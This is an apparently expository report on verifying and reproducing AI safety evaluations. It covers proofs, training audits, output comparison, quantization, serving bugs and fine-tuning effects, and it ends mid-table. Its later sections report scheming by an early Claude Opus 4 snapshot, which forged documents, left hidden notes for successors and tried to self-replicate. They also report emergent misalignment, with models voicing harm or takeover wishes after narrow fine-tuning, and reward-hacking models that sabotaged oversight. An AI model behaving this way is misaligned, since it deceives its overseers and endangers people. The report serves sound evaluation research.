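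Making the proofs is slow. For the largest language model in the study, which had 250,000 parameters, each proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to make and needed a 219-gigabyte key, although checking it took under three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for each token it writes, so a 100-token answer would take more than three days unless several machines shared the work. Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations the model performs. An image decoder with about a million parameters performs fewer operations, so its proof took only 142 seconds. A model with a trillion parameters would have four million times as many as the study's language model, and South and colleagues accept that their system isn't practical for frontier models.

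One of their ideas might still help with disputed results. The developer can save the inputs and outputs during the test, then prove particular answers later if someone challenges them. An outsider could pick twenty stored answers at random and ask for proofs of only those, which would take much less computation than proving the whole test. If proof systems become fast enough, this would be a good use for retained samples.

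Such proofs cover only the model's own calculations. Grading by experts or another model needs separate evidence, as do the practice server's responses in a hacking test. A customer would also need a new proof for each answer to know that the company was serving the same weights, because a proof of one answer doesn't show which weights produced the others.

### Re-running parts of the training

Sometimes the dispute is over where a checkpoint came from. A developer might say that its released model is the tested checkpoint plus a few days of fine-tuning. Comparing hashes can't confirm this, because even a tiny change to the weights produces a completely different hash. Repeating all the training would be expensive, and two runs from different starting points end with different weights even if both are done honestly. A short stretch of training from a saved starting point is much easier to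 reproduce.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether someone trained a model as they claim. The trainer first publishes a plan covering the data, the model's design and the training settings. For each segment of 50 training steps, the trainer saves the starting weights, the end weights and the order of the data. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes one hash covering all of that pass's segments. A random draw decides which segments to check, but only after the trainer has published the hash. The verifier loads the starting weights, repeats the 50 steps and measures how far the result is from the trainer's saved end weights. Small differences are normal because GPUs don't always do arithmetic in exactly the same way.

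If a fraction *s* of a run's segments is fake and the verifier checks *k* segments, the run goes undetected with a probability of at most (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With ten checks, a run that is 10% fake should go undetected at most 35% of the time, and a run that is 30% fake at most 3% of the time. In the experiments, the rates were 31–49% and 2–4%, and they exceeded the limits mostly because of chance in which segments were drawn. Catching 95% of runs that are 10% fake would take 29 checks.

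These experiments used models of about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Checking ten segments took less than two seconds, but the whole procedure used 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mainly because the verifier also did a full training run for comparison. That would be impractical for a frontier model. Checking only the segments would take far less compute, though the verifier would still need the training data and enough chips to train the model for 50 steps.

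Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the current version doesn't require each segment to start where the previous one ended, or the last one to end at the submitted weights. Someone could therefore train one model honestly, publish hashes of its segments and submit a different model. Requiring both would fix this, but the researchers have not implemented it yet. Random checks are also poor at finding a small, deliberate change. If the trainer tampered with a single segment to plant a hidden behaviour, ten checks would have found it only 1.5% to 12% of the time in these runs.

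*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifiable audits and proof of how a model was trained among the field's unsolved problems. The prototypes above show that solutions are possible for small models.

### Comparing outputs alone

Most outsiders will have no access to the weights, the secure hardware or the training data. They can only send prompts to a provider's service and read the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) show in *Model Equality Testing* that this is often enough to tell two models apart.

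Their basic test uses 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue. The tester collects about ten continuations per prompt from a reference copy of the model, and ten more from the service under test. The test compares pairs of continuations of the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. It then combines the average counts into a distance between the two samples, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

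MMD = similarity within the reference sample + similarity within the service's sample − 2 × similarity between the samples

For example, suppose that two continuations from the reference copy match at 12 positions on average, as do two from the service, but a continuation from the reference copy and one from the service match at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both samples came from the same model, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can randomly divide all the continuations into two groups, calculate the distance between the groups, and repeat this a thousand times. If the distance is almost never 6 or more, the two models probably differ.

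With these sample sizes, the test detected changes such as quantization and hidden watermarks a median of 77.4% of the time. It did much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and tested on Wikipedia. This is encouraging for re-evaluation, where a mismatch would likely come from using a slightly different checkpoint of the same model.

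Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services run by nine companies in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. They counted a service as different only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven of the 31 (35%) did, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. These figures are two years old, and the companies may have changed their services since.

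A difference in outputs doesn't show which part of the system changed, or whether the change matters. On coding problems, the distance between two services' outputs was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. The forum post *the name is not the model* compares two routes to a model with the same name and finds that they refused different requests. Through Google's own service, 73% of refusals cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the tester's prompt. Further along the other route, no refusals cited it. An evaluator who saw only the difference in refusals might attribute it to the weights, though an instruction somewhere in the serving system may have caused it.

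Passing the test is also weak evidence that a service is genuine. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It found that one service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave different outputs from the official versions on maths and science questions. The paper warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the test and doesn't certify the service. A service could match the official model on Wikipedia articles and differ on questions about explosives, so a safety evaluator should include prompts from the disputed safety evaluation.

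A dishonest provider could also change its model and then tune the new version to give the old answers on the prompts it expects auditors to use, as Ristea and Mavroudis describe. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* addresses providers that detect an auditor's requests and send them to the genuine model. Its method compares the service with a genuine copy that the auditor runs, using requests that are hard to distinguish from normal use.

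Other recent work aims to make monitoring cheaper. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method that sends the same prompts to every model and adds up evidence of change over time. It contrasts this with an earlier method, B3IT, which looks for prompts where a particular model is almost equally likely to choose either of two tokens. Small changes to the model can alter which token is more likely, but the tester may have to find new prompts after each change. A fixed set avoids this work, though it is presumably easier for a provider to recognise. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for relays, which pass users' requests on to a model elsewhere.

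Outsiders have no genuine copy of a closed model to run, so they must use answers that somebody collected earlier as the reference for comparison. A developer could make this easy by saving ten answers to each of 25 harmless prompts when it runs its safety tests, and publishing them. Anyone could then compare the current service with the tested one. They might need permission, because six of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

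### Tying the published score to the file

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the developer published the hash, but not that the published score came from that file. Suppose the developer with a hundred hacking exercises publishes the hash of checkpoint A, but an engineer tests checkpoint B by mistake, and the company reports B's score of 18 as A's. Later, an evaluator receives A, confirms the hash and gets 26. The evaluator might wrongly conclude that the developer had lied or hadn't tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

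The evaluator could use the retained samples to detect the mistake. They could have checkpoint A answer the original prompts again and compare the new answers with the stored ones, using the test from Gao and colleagues. This requires several stored answers to each prompt, and it may miss a small difference between checkpoints. The hardware and numerical precision would have to be close to the original, because they can also change the outputs.

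A record made during the test would be better evidence. The test software should hash each weight file as it loads it, so that nobody has to type in a checkpoint's name. It should also hash the tokenizer, system prompt, filters, harness, questions and grader, and record the sampling settings. The developer would deposit this part of the record with an outside body before the run starts. When the run ends, the software would add hashes of the transcripts and scores. Every run should have a number, including those that crashed or were stopped early. Otherwise the developer could test five checkpoints and hand over only the most convenient record.

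This is a proposal, but it needs only ordinary software and would add very little to the cost of a test. It would have caught the mix-up between A and B, because the record would contain B's hash. It wouldn't stop a developer determined to cheat, who could alter the software to record A's hash while running B. To rule that out, an outside evaluator would have to control the run, or the developer would have to use secure hardware of the kind Schnabl and colleagues propose. Honest mistakes are probably more common than forged records, so recording the hash is worthwhile while secure hardware remains impractical for large models.

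The developer should print the record's hash next to the score in the system card, so that it can't swap in another record later. An evaluator could then trace the score to the record, and the record to the preserved checkpoint. For claims about the product on sale, the API would also have to return a hash of the model and safeguards that produced each answer. Customers would have to trust that hash unless the provider also used secure hardware, but it would at least be a specific claim that an inspector could check.

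## Running preserved weights again and getting different behaviour

If the hash of a preserved weights file still matches after five years, the weights are the same as on the day of the original test. But the model's score also depends on the serving software, the chips it runs on, the tools connected to the model and the grading method, and all of these change over the years. An outsider who gets a different score from a preserved checkpoint has to rule out these changes as the cause before disputing the developer's result.

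### Temperature and chance

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The temperature *T* controls how strongly the software favours high scores. A token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Suppose a reply to a harmful request can start with either "I" (for "I can't help with that") or "Sure", and that at a temperature of 1 the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "I". At 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, and the chance of "Sure" drops from 20% to about 6%. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses, so the choice between "I" and "Sure" can determine the rest of the reply.

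In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt at every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). For 18% to 28% of the prompts, the model refused in some of these twenty configurations and complied in others. So a single new answer that differs from the stored one is very weak evidence that anything has changed.

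Using the wrong temperature is worse than using a different seed because it can change the average result. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama-based models more harmful on average in every case, but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones. An evaluator who has to guess a missing temperature can't assume that a wrong guess will leave the average unchanged.

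### Different answers at temperature zero

A model's answers usually still vary at temperature zero, even though that setting should remove chance completely. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, reports sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

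The behaviour differs because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding a second 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. When two tokens have nearly the same score, a difference like this can change which one scores higher, and everything after that token may differ too.

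A model's answer to a user depends on how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Engineers often blame the parts of a chip that work at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found that this isn't the main problem, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same answers.

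To fix this, the researchers rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. A company serving millions of customers might not accept that slowdown, but it is trivial for a safety test of a few thousand prompts.

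The fix works only while the rest of the system stays the same. Thinking Machines say that a different chip or software version may still give different results, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the GPUs can change the responses significantly. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought. Someone who reruns a 2026 checkpoint on 2031 chips should not expect it to reproduce the stored answers word for word.

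Most of these differences don't affect the verdict. For *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) sent 520 harmful instructions to SmolLM2-1.7B twice at temperature zero, shuffling the order the second time so that different prompts shared a batch. At 16-bit precision, 92% of the answers were identical, and only one of the 520 switched between refusing and not refusing.

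### Lower numerical precision

Quantization is a more serious problem. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values and takes about a quarter of the space of the usual 16-bit version. An evaluator may be tempted to use one because the full model doesn't fit on the available chips and the copy usually seems to work just as well.

A preserved model may refuse less often if it is run again in quantized form. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared quantized builds of six models with the originals. In seven of the eleven 4-bit builds made with two of the methods, AWQ and GPTQ, text quality held up or improved while the refusal rate fell by roughly 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, whose score on a standard measure of text quality rose by 8.5 points, so a check of answer quality alone would have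 missed the drop in refusals.

Other measurements show much smaller changes. In Kadadekar's own data, builds in four common formats for home computers, from Q4_K_M (about 4 bits) to Q8_0 (about 8), never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, as judged by another model. Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters, using a different 4-bit method and correcting the automatic scores against human labels. They estimate that quantization raised harmful compliance from 28.0% to 30.6%. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, varied precision and temperature together. Abbas and colleagues report that Prasad and Pal found standard 4-bit quantization close to neutral for most models, and that temperature had a larger effect.

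Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers an explanation for these disagreements. Kaya compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of three small models in two tests. The first begins the model's reply with eight tokens of a compliant answer and checks whether the model continues with harmful content. In the second, the model receives jailbreak prompts (requests written to bypass its refusals) and writes the whole reply itself.

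| Change at 4 bits, in percentage points | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with jailbreak prompts | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Harmful content after a forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant. The Llama model hadn't become better at recognizing harm, since it also refused harmless requests worded like jailbreaks more often.

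For the two models whose behaviour had shifted, Kaya then made random changes to the original weights, equal in size to those from quantization. Some of each model's six random versions shifted one way and some the other, and the average shift was close to zero. Scaling the real rounding errors up or down made the shift larger or smaller in near proportion. The effect therefore comes from the particular pattern of rounding, and two 4-bit copies of one model made with different tools can behave differently, so the number of bits isn't enough to predict how a copy will behave.

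8-bit versions seem safer, at least for averages. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted a rate significantly after correction for multiple tests, although 3% to 10% of individual verdicts changed in the forced-start test. One popular 8-bit method makes the batch problem much worse. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled the 520 instructions at 8 bits, only 4% of SmolLM2-1.7B's answers stayed the same and 35 verdicts flipped, though the flips nearly cancelled out, with 15 one way and 20 the other.

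Precision can also drop without any change to the weights, so a hash of the weight files would still match. While a model writes, it keeps intermediate results for the earlier text in the KV cache, which much serving software can compress to save memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested the effect of this compression on eleven models of up to 72 billion parameters in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, barely changed.

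Kadadekar, Abbas and colleagues, and Kaya tested models with at most about seven billion parameters, so their figures may not carry over to the largest models. The figures are still good reason for an evaluator to insist on the original precision. If that is impossible, the evaluator has to compare the compressed copy's answers with the original's stored answers, because the copy's size and fluency don't reliably show whether it behaves like the original.

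### Faults in the serving system

A provider can also lower a model's quality by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025.

The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and those servers gave worse answers. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on 29 August spread the load across servers differently, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the period. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at only 0.18% of requests.

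Even a 0.8% chance of a bad reply matters for long tests. If a hacking exercise takes 50 requests and each has an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, about a third of exercises will include at least one bad reply. The chances weren't actually independent, because a user whose request reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Fewer exercises would therefore have been affected, but those would have contained more bad replies.

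The second bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which a tester would probably notice. The third was harder to spot. Anthropic's software saved time by using an approximate method to find the most likely next tokens, but a fault in the compiler (the program that prepares code for the chip) sometimes made the method drop the most likely token. The error depended on details such as the batch size and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until August, when the engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Whoever updates the serving software for a preserved checkpoint could make the same mistake.

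Anthropic's usual checks, which include safety evaluations, missed the problem. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and plans to run them continuously on the live service. An outsider who tested Sonnet 4 through the API that August would have been even less likely to notice the problem, and might have reported a capability score that was too low.

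InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026, which affected different groups of users at different times. The changes did not affect the API or the weights. Someone testing the same model through the API and through Claude Code in those weeks could have got different results solely because of the harness.

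Running the checkpoint on a separate machine, outside the live service, rules out misrouting but not compiler faults, which are copied over with the software.

### Tools, websites and graders

Tests in which the model uses tools depend on many things outside the model. A website may have moved, added a login page or started to block automated visitors. The version of a program that the model tries to install may no longer be available. Even a preserved practice server can break when its security certificates expire. Most of these failures make the model look less capable than it is, so a repeated test of hacking ability could understate the risk.

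The prompt can also change slightly from day to day because it includes the date. The template that formats messages for Llama 3.2 inserts one, and Kaya had to hold the date constant so that runs on different days would be comparable.

A grader that is a hosted model may have changed or disappeared. *Silent Updates* notes that Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek offer general model names that they switch to newer versions. A harness that calls its grader by such a name will get a different grader after the next update, with no error message. If the provider has retired the grader, the evaluator at least finds out immediately.

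Changing the grader matters more when a result is close to a threshold. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 re-mark 11,470 answers that a smaller model had marked. The two agreed on 89.9% of them, and the swap didn't clear any of the builds with large drops in refusals. But a 10% disagreement could easily move a score of 18 past a threshold of 20. Some graders also miss many more harmful responses than others. Abbas and colleagues found that, on the same 86 responses, a program called WildGuard caught 81.5% of the harmful or partly harmful ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 55.6%.

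A simple keyword grader can fail too. The first one Abbas and colleagues used searched for phrases such as "I can't" and missed the refusals of one model family because those models wrote a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. A rebuilt harness that handles punctuation differently could break an old grader in the same way.

### When the test has become public

Developers worry about published test questions because a later model may learn the answers in training. This can't happen to a preserved checkpoint, because its training ended before the questions came out. If some questions were already public during training, the model may have memorised them, but it had that advantage in the original test too.

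Publishing the test material can still affect a re-run if the model can browse the web. Suppose a blog posts a 2026 hacking exercise and its solution in 2028. A checkpoint with a search tool might find the page and copy the answer, which would raise its score without any change in its ability. The answers could also reach the model through the test harness, for example in an updated document database or in notes saved from an earlier run.

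Cutting off the internet prevents this, but it also changes the test if the model originally had access. A better option is to save the pages the model visits in the first run and serve those copies in the rerun, though this fails if the model requests a page that nobody saved. If the evaluator has to allow live browsing, they should log every page the model opens and search the logs for the test's own text. They can then discard any exercise where the model found the solution.

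### The replay check

Before running the disputed test, the evaluator should check whether the rebuilt setup still behaves like the original. The procedure proposed below borrows from Kaya's design, which sends the same prompts to two versions of a model and compares any change with the change a nearly identical version produces.

1. Format the retained prompts with the rebuilt software and compare the resulting tokens with the stored ones. Every token should match, since there is no randomness at this stage.
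2. Have the current grader mark the *stored* outputs. The model plays no part in this, so any new verdicts come from the grader.
3. Run the commands that solved each exercise originally against the rebuilt servers. If a stored solution no longer works, the server has changed.
4. Have the checkpoint answer a fixed set of retained prompts at the original settings, and compare the answers with the stored ones.

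The fourth step needs the most care, and its prompts should come from undisputed tests. If the evaluator used the disputed test itself, an error in the developer's result would look like a fault in the setup, and the evaluator might keep adjusting the setup until it reproduced the error. For tests in which the model uses tools, the evaluator can show the model a stored transcript up to some point and compare its next command with the recorded one, which doesn't require a working server.

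The comparison should cover rates, such as the share of prompts refused, as well as individual answers. A quick check is to calculate the probability the rebuilt setup assigns to the stored answers, but passing it isn't enough. When Kaya added half of the 4-bit rounding error to the Llama model, this measure barely moved, yet the model's compliance rate on jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. The set of prompts also has to be large. A copy of Qwen2.5-3B built to imitate the 4-bit version shifted by only 0.7 points on 150 prompts, but by 4.8 points on all 562.

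Before the replay, the evaluator and the developer should agree in writing on how large a difference disqualifies the setup. Kaya counted two versions as equivalent if the likely range of the difference stayed within 5 points either way. That margin would be far too wide for the developer whose model solved 18 hacking exercises when the limit was 20. In that case, the two sides might allow one changed verdict from the grader and require all 18 stored solutions to work. For the fourth step, the developer can help by running the replay prompts twice on the original setup at the time of the first test. The difference between those two runs shows how much variation is normal and can inform the choice of a formal significance test.

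If the setup fails the check, the evaluator should look for the cause, fix it and repeat the check, keeping a record of every attempt. The stored outputs may, for example, have come from a different checkpoint. If the setup never passes, the evaluator can still run the test and publish the score, but should describe the result as a re-evaluation under changed conditions, not a replication.

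## How later fine-tuning changes safety results

Developers usually keep training a model after its first safety tests. They may want to fix a fault the tests found or add a skill customers want. If they publish the weights, other people can train the model too. Each new version may have different safety results from the checkpoint the developer originally tested, even if the extra training had nothing to do with safety.

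Fine-tuning gives a model example answers and adjusts its weights to make similar answers more likely. The weights that help it solve maths problems also help it refuse dangerous requests, so changing them to improve its maths can also affect its refusals. If none of the examples contains a refusal, nothing in the training keeps the model's refusals from weakening.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

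In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), citing that paper and another, notes that the rate of unsafe answers sometimes peaks after as few as 100 harmless examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes similar damage to a small Llama 2 chat model after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Deliberately harmful training does far more damage. In a study by Lermen and Rogers-Smith, Llama 2 and Mixtral models refused all unsafe instructions before this training and about 1% afterwards.

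Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens safety in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and measured a substantial loss of safety in both, though harmful data caused a larger one. Its training method, which protects the internal patterns behind refusals, preserved much more of the models' safety while still teaching them the maths. The loss of safety therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

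Other estimates are smaller. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a finding by Rim and colleagues that harmless fine-tuning raised harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The damage may also be repairable. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that produces refusals, and that this explains why safety is easy to lose and why developers can recover it.

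### Emergent misalignment

Training on one narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When they asked it about other subjects, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. A copy trained on secure code didn't behave this way, which suggested that the insecure code, rather than fine-tuning in general, was responsible.

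The rates depend heavily on the training data and the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues got a much higher rate on eight questions they picked afterwards for their interesting answers than on 48 they had chosen in advance. The table compares these rates with those in two 2026 papers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tested models trained on narrow medical, finance and sports data, and *Position* argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence.

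| Training data | Test questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 8, picked afterwards | 20% |
| Insecure code | 48, fixed in advance | 6% |
| Medical | 168 on other subjects | 26.8% |
| Finance | 168 on other subjects | 34.5% |
| Sports | 168 on other subjects | 27.3% |
| Harmless aesthetic preferences | 8 | 5.88% of coherent answers |
| Harmless scatological preferences | 8 | 4.52% of coherent answers |

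*Position* notes that its two rates are close to the 4.01% Kaczér and colleagues reported for deliberately bad code, and concludes that harmless data can also cause emergent misalignment. But a rate of 5% is hard to interpret without the same model's rate before training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o scored 7% for misalignment before they gave it any bad data. Its failures were of a few narrow kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

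Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also ran the most careful controls. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either set of wrong answers, but not on the correct ones. For example, a version trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

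In these experiments, the helpful-only version of GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the safety-trained one. The researchers then trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. When they rewarded bad answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. An evaluator therefore can't assume that extra training will affect a helpful-only version and the public version equally.

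More realistic training had weaker effects. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned before training or had become slightly incoherent after it.

Emergent misalignment from insecure code is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested twelve open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and repeated both with a second random seed. Every trained model completed 240 sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Because training on secure code also reduced alignment somewhat, Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently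 misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard with both seeds, and three other models met it with only one. Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 0.99 points with one seed, which wasn't statistically significant, and 2.06 with the other, which was. Two companies could therefore fine-tune the same checkpoint on the same data and get different safety results by chance. Larger models generally had larger gaps, although models with more than 200 billion parameters accounted for most of that pattern.

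Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice made all twelve models misaligned on the same test. This is less surprising than the result for code, because many of the test sentences are about safety and harm, which bad medical advice directly involves.

Safety results also depend on when fine-tuning stops. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, while the gap between the secure and insecure versions was still near zero, but the gap then grew quickly. In five of the seven misaligned runs, stopping earlier would have avoided a significant gap while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Stopping early doesn't fully solve the problem, because the early-stopped Qwen3-235B still behaved much like the fully trained version when the researchers gave it adversarial prompts.

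Developers can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues compared the internal activity of GPT-4o before and after the bad training, and found that a pattern associated with toxic characters had become stronger. Adding this pattern to the original model caused misalignment, and suppressing it in the trained models reduced misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that other patterns had become weaker and that strengthening some of them restored better behaviour. Further training also works. Just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The first and last checkpoints of a training run could therefore pass a safety test that one in the middle would fail.

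Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some early evidence that the original model's internal activity on the test questions can partly predict its alignment scores after fine-tuning. An evaluator short of time might use this to decide which questions to repeat first, but would still have to test the fine-tuned model.

### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

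Later training can also make a model safer, as it did for Claude Opus 4. Before releasing the model, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for scheming, which means deceiving or sabotaging the people in charge to pursue a goal. Apollo found more strategic deception in the snapshot than in any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs, the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for its successors or tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside Anthropic.

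Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published with the models on 22 May, includes Apollo's summary and Anthropic's reply. Anthropic agreed that the increase in scheming since Claude Sonnet 3.7 was highly concerning. It blamed the behaviour mostly on early snapshots' willingness to obey harmful system prompts, and noted that most of Apollo's scenarios included an instruction to pursue a goal above all else. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It didn't think the omission was the only cause, and it needed several kinds of extra training to fix the problem.

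Anthropic had evidence that the extra training worked. In one of its own tests, the system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots almost always complied, but the final model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but it believed, based on similar scenarios of its own, that the model would behave roughly like its other deployed models. When Opus 4 came out, Apollo's advice and Anthropic's reassurance were therefore based on different checkpoints and different tests.

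With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research published the missing comparison four weeks later, on 19 June 2025. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares Apollo's results for the early snapshot and the released model on seven tasks. When Apollo gave the models no goal, or a goal without urging them to pursue it, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot. When Apollo gave them a goal and added that nothing else mattered, the released model schemed less on four tasks and more on three, and the overall rate didn't change significantly.

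The final model was therefore better, as Anthropic had said, but only in the milder setting. Even there, it schemed more than any of the Sonnet models, which casts some doubt on Anthropic's belief that it was roughly in line with the company's other models. The results are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation, because if obedience to system prompts had been the main problem, fixing it should have helped most where the prompts were most forceful. Perhaps it didn't because many of Apollo's goals, such as promoting renewable energy, aren't harmful in themselves, so training the model to resist harmful prompts may not have changed how it pursued them.

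Apollo Research also remained unsure whether its own warning had been too cautious. It said these tests mix a model's ability to scheme with its inclination to do so, and that their results are hard to translate into real-world recommendations. In hindsight, it would have recommended investigating the cause and doing more safety training before deployment.

Later assessments have often used checkpoints closer to release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page describes the GPT-5.4 checkpoint Apollo tested in March 2026 as "near-final" and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint it tested in April as a "representative final checkpoint". Testing later leaves less time for the model to change, but a few steps were enough to produce the gap in DeepSeek-V3.1. An evaluator should ask what training came after the test and whether anyone has compared the tested and released versions.

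Anthropic ran new evaluations of alignment and dangerous capabilities on Claude Opus 4.1, an updated version of Opus 4, and reported them in the *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum*.

### Updates to a model already in service

Providers update models that people are already using, so customers can get a descendant without asking for one. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions and found large differences in some of the answers. The main objection to reading this as a decline is that behaviour can change without a loss of ability. For example, if a newer model puts formatting marks around its code, a test that runs the answer exactly as written will fail it even if the code is correct. A fall in a hacking score could have the same cause, so the evaluator should read some of the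 failed answers before concluding that the model has become less dangerous.

Researchers have since developed less resource-intensive ways to detect changes, such as the fingerprinting methods covered earlier, but these don't show whether a change affects safety. Providers' own notes usually don't either. *Silent Updates* found that eight of nine providers keep a public changelog, but only two flag changes relevant to safety.

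The study also proposes rules for when a provider should disclose a change or repeat its safety tests. Existing rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial", usually without defining the word. The proposal would replace this with three triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
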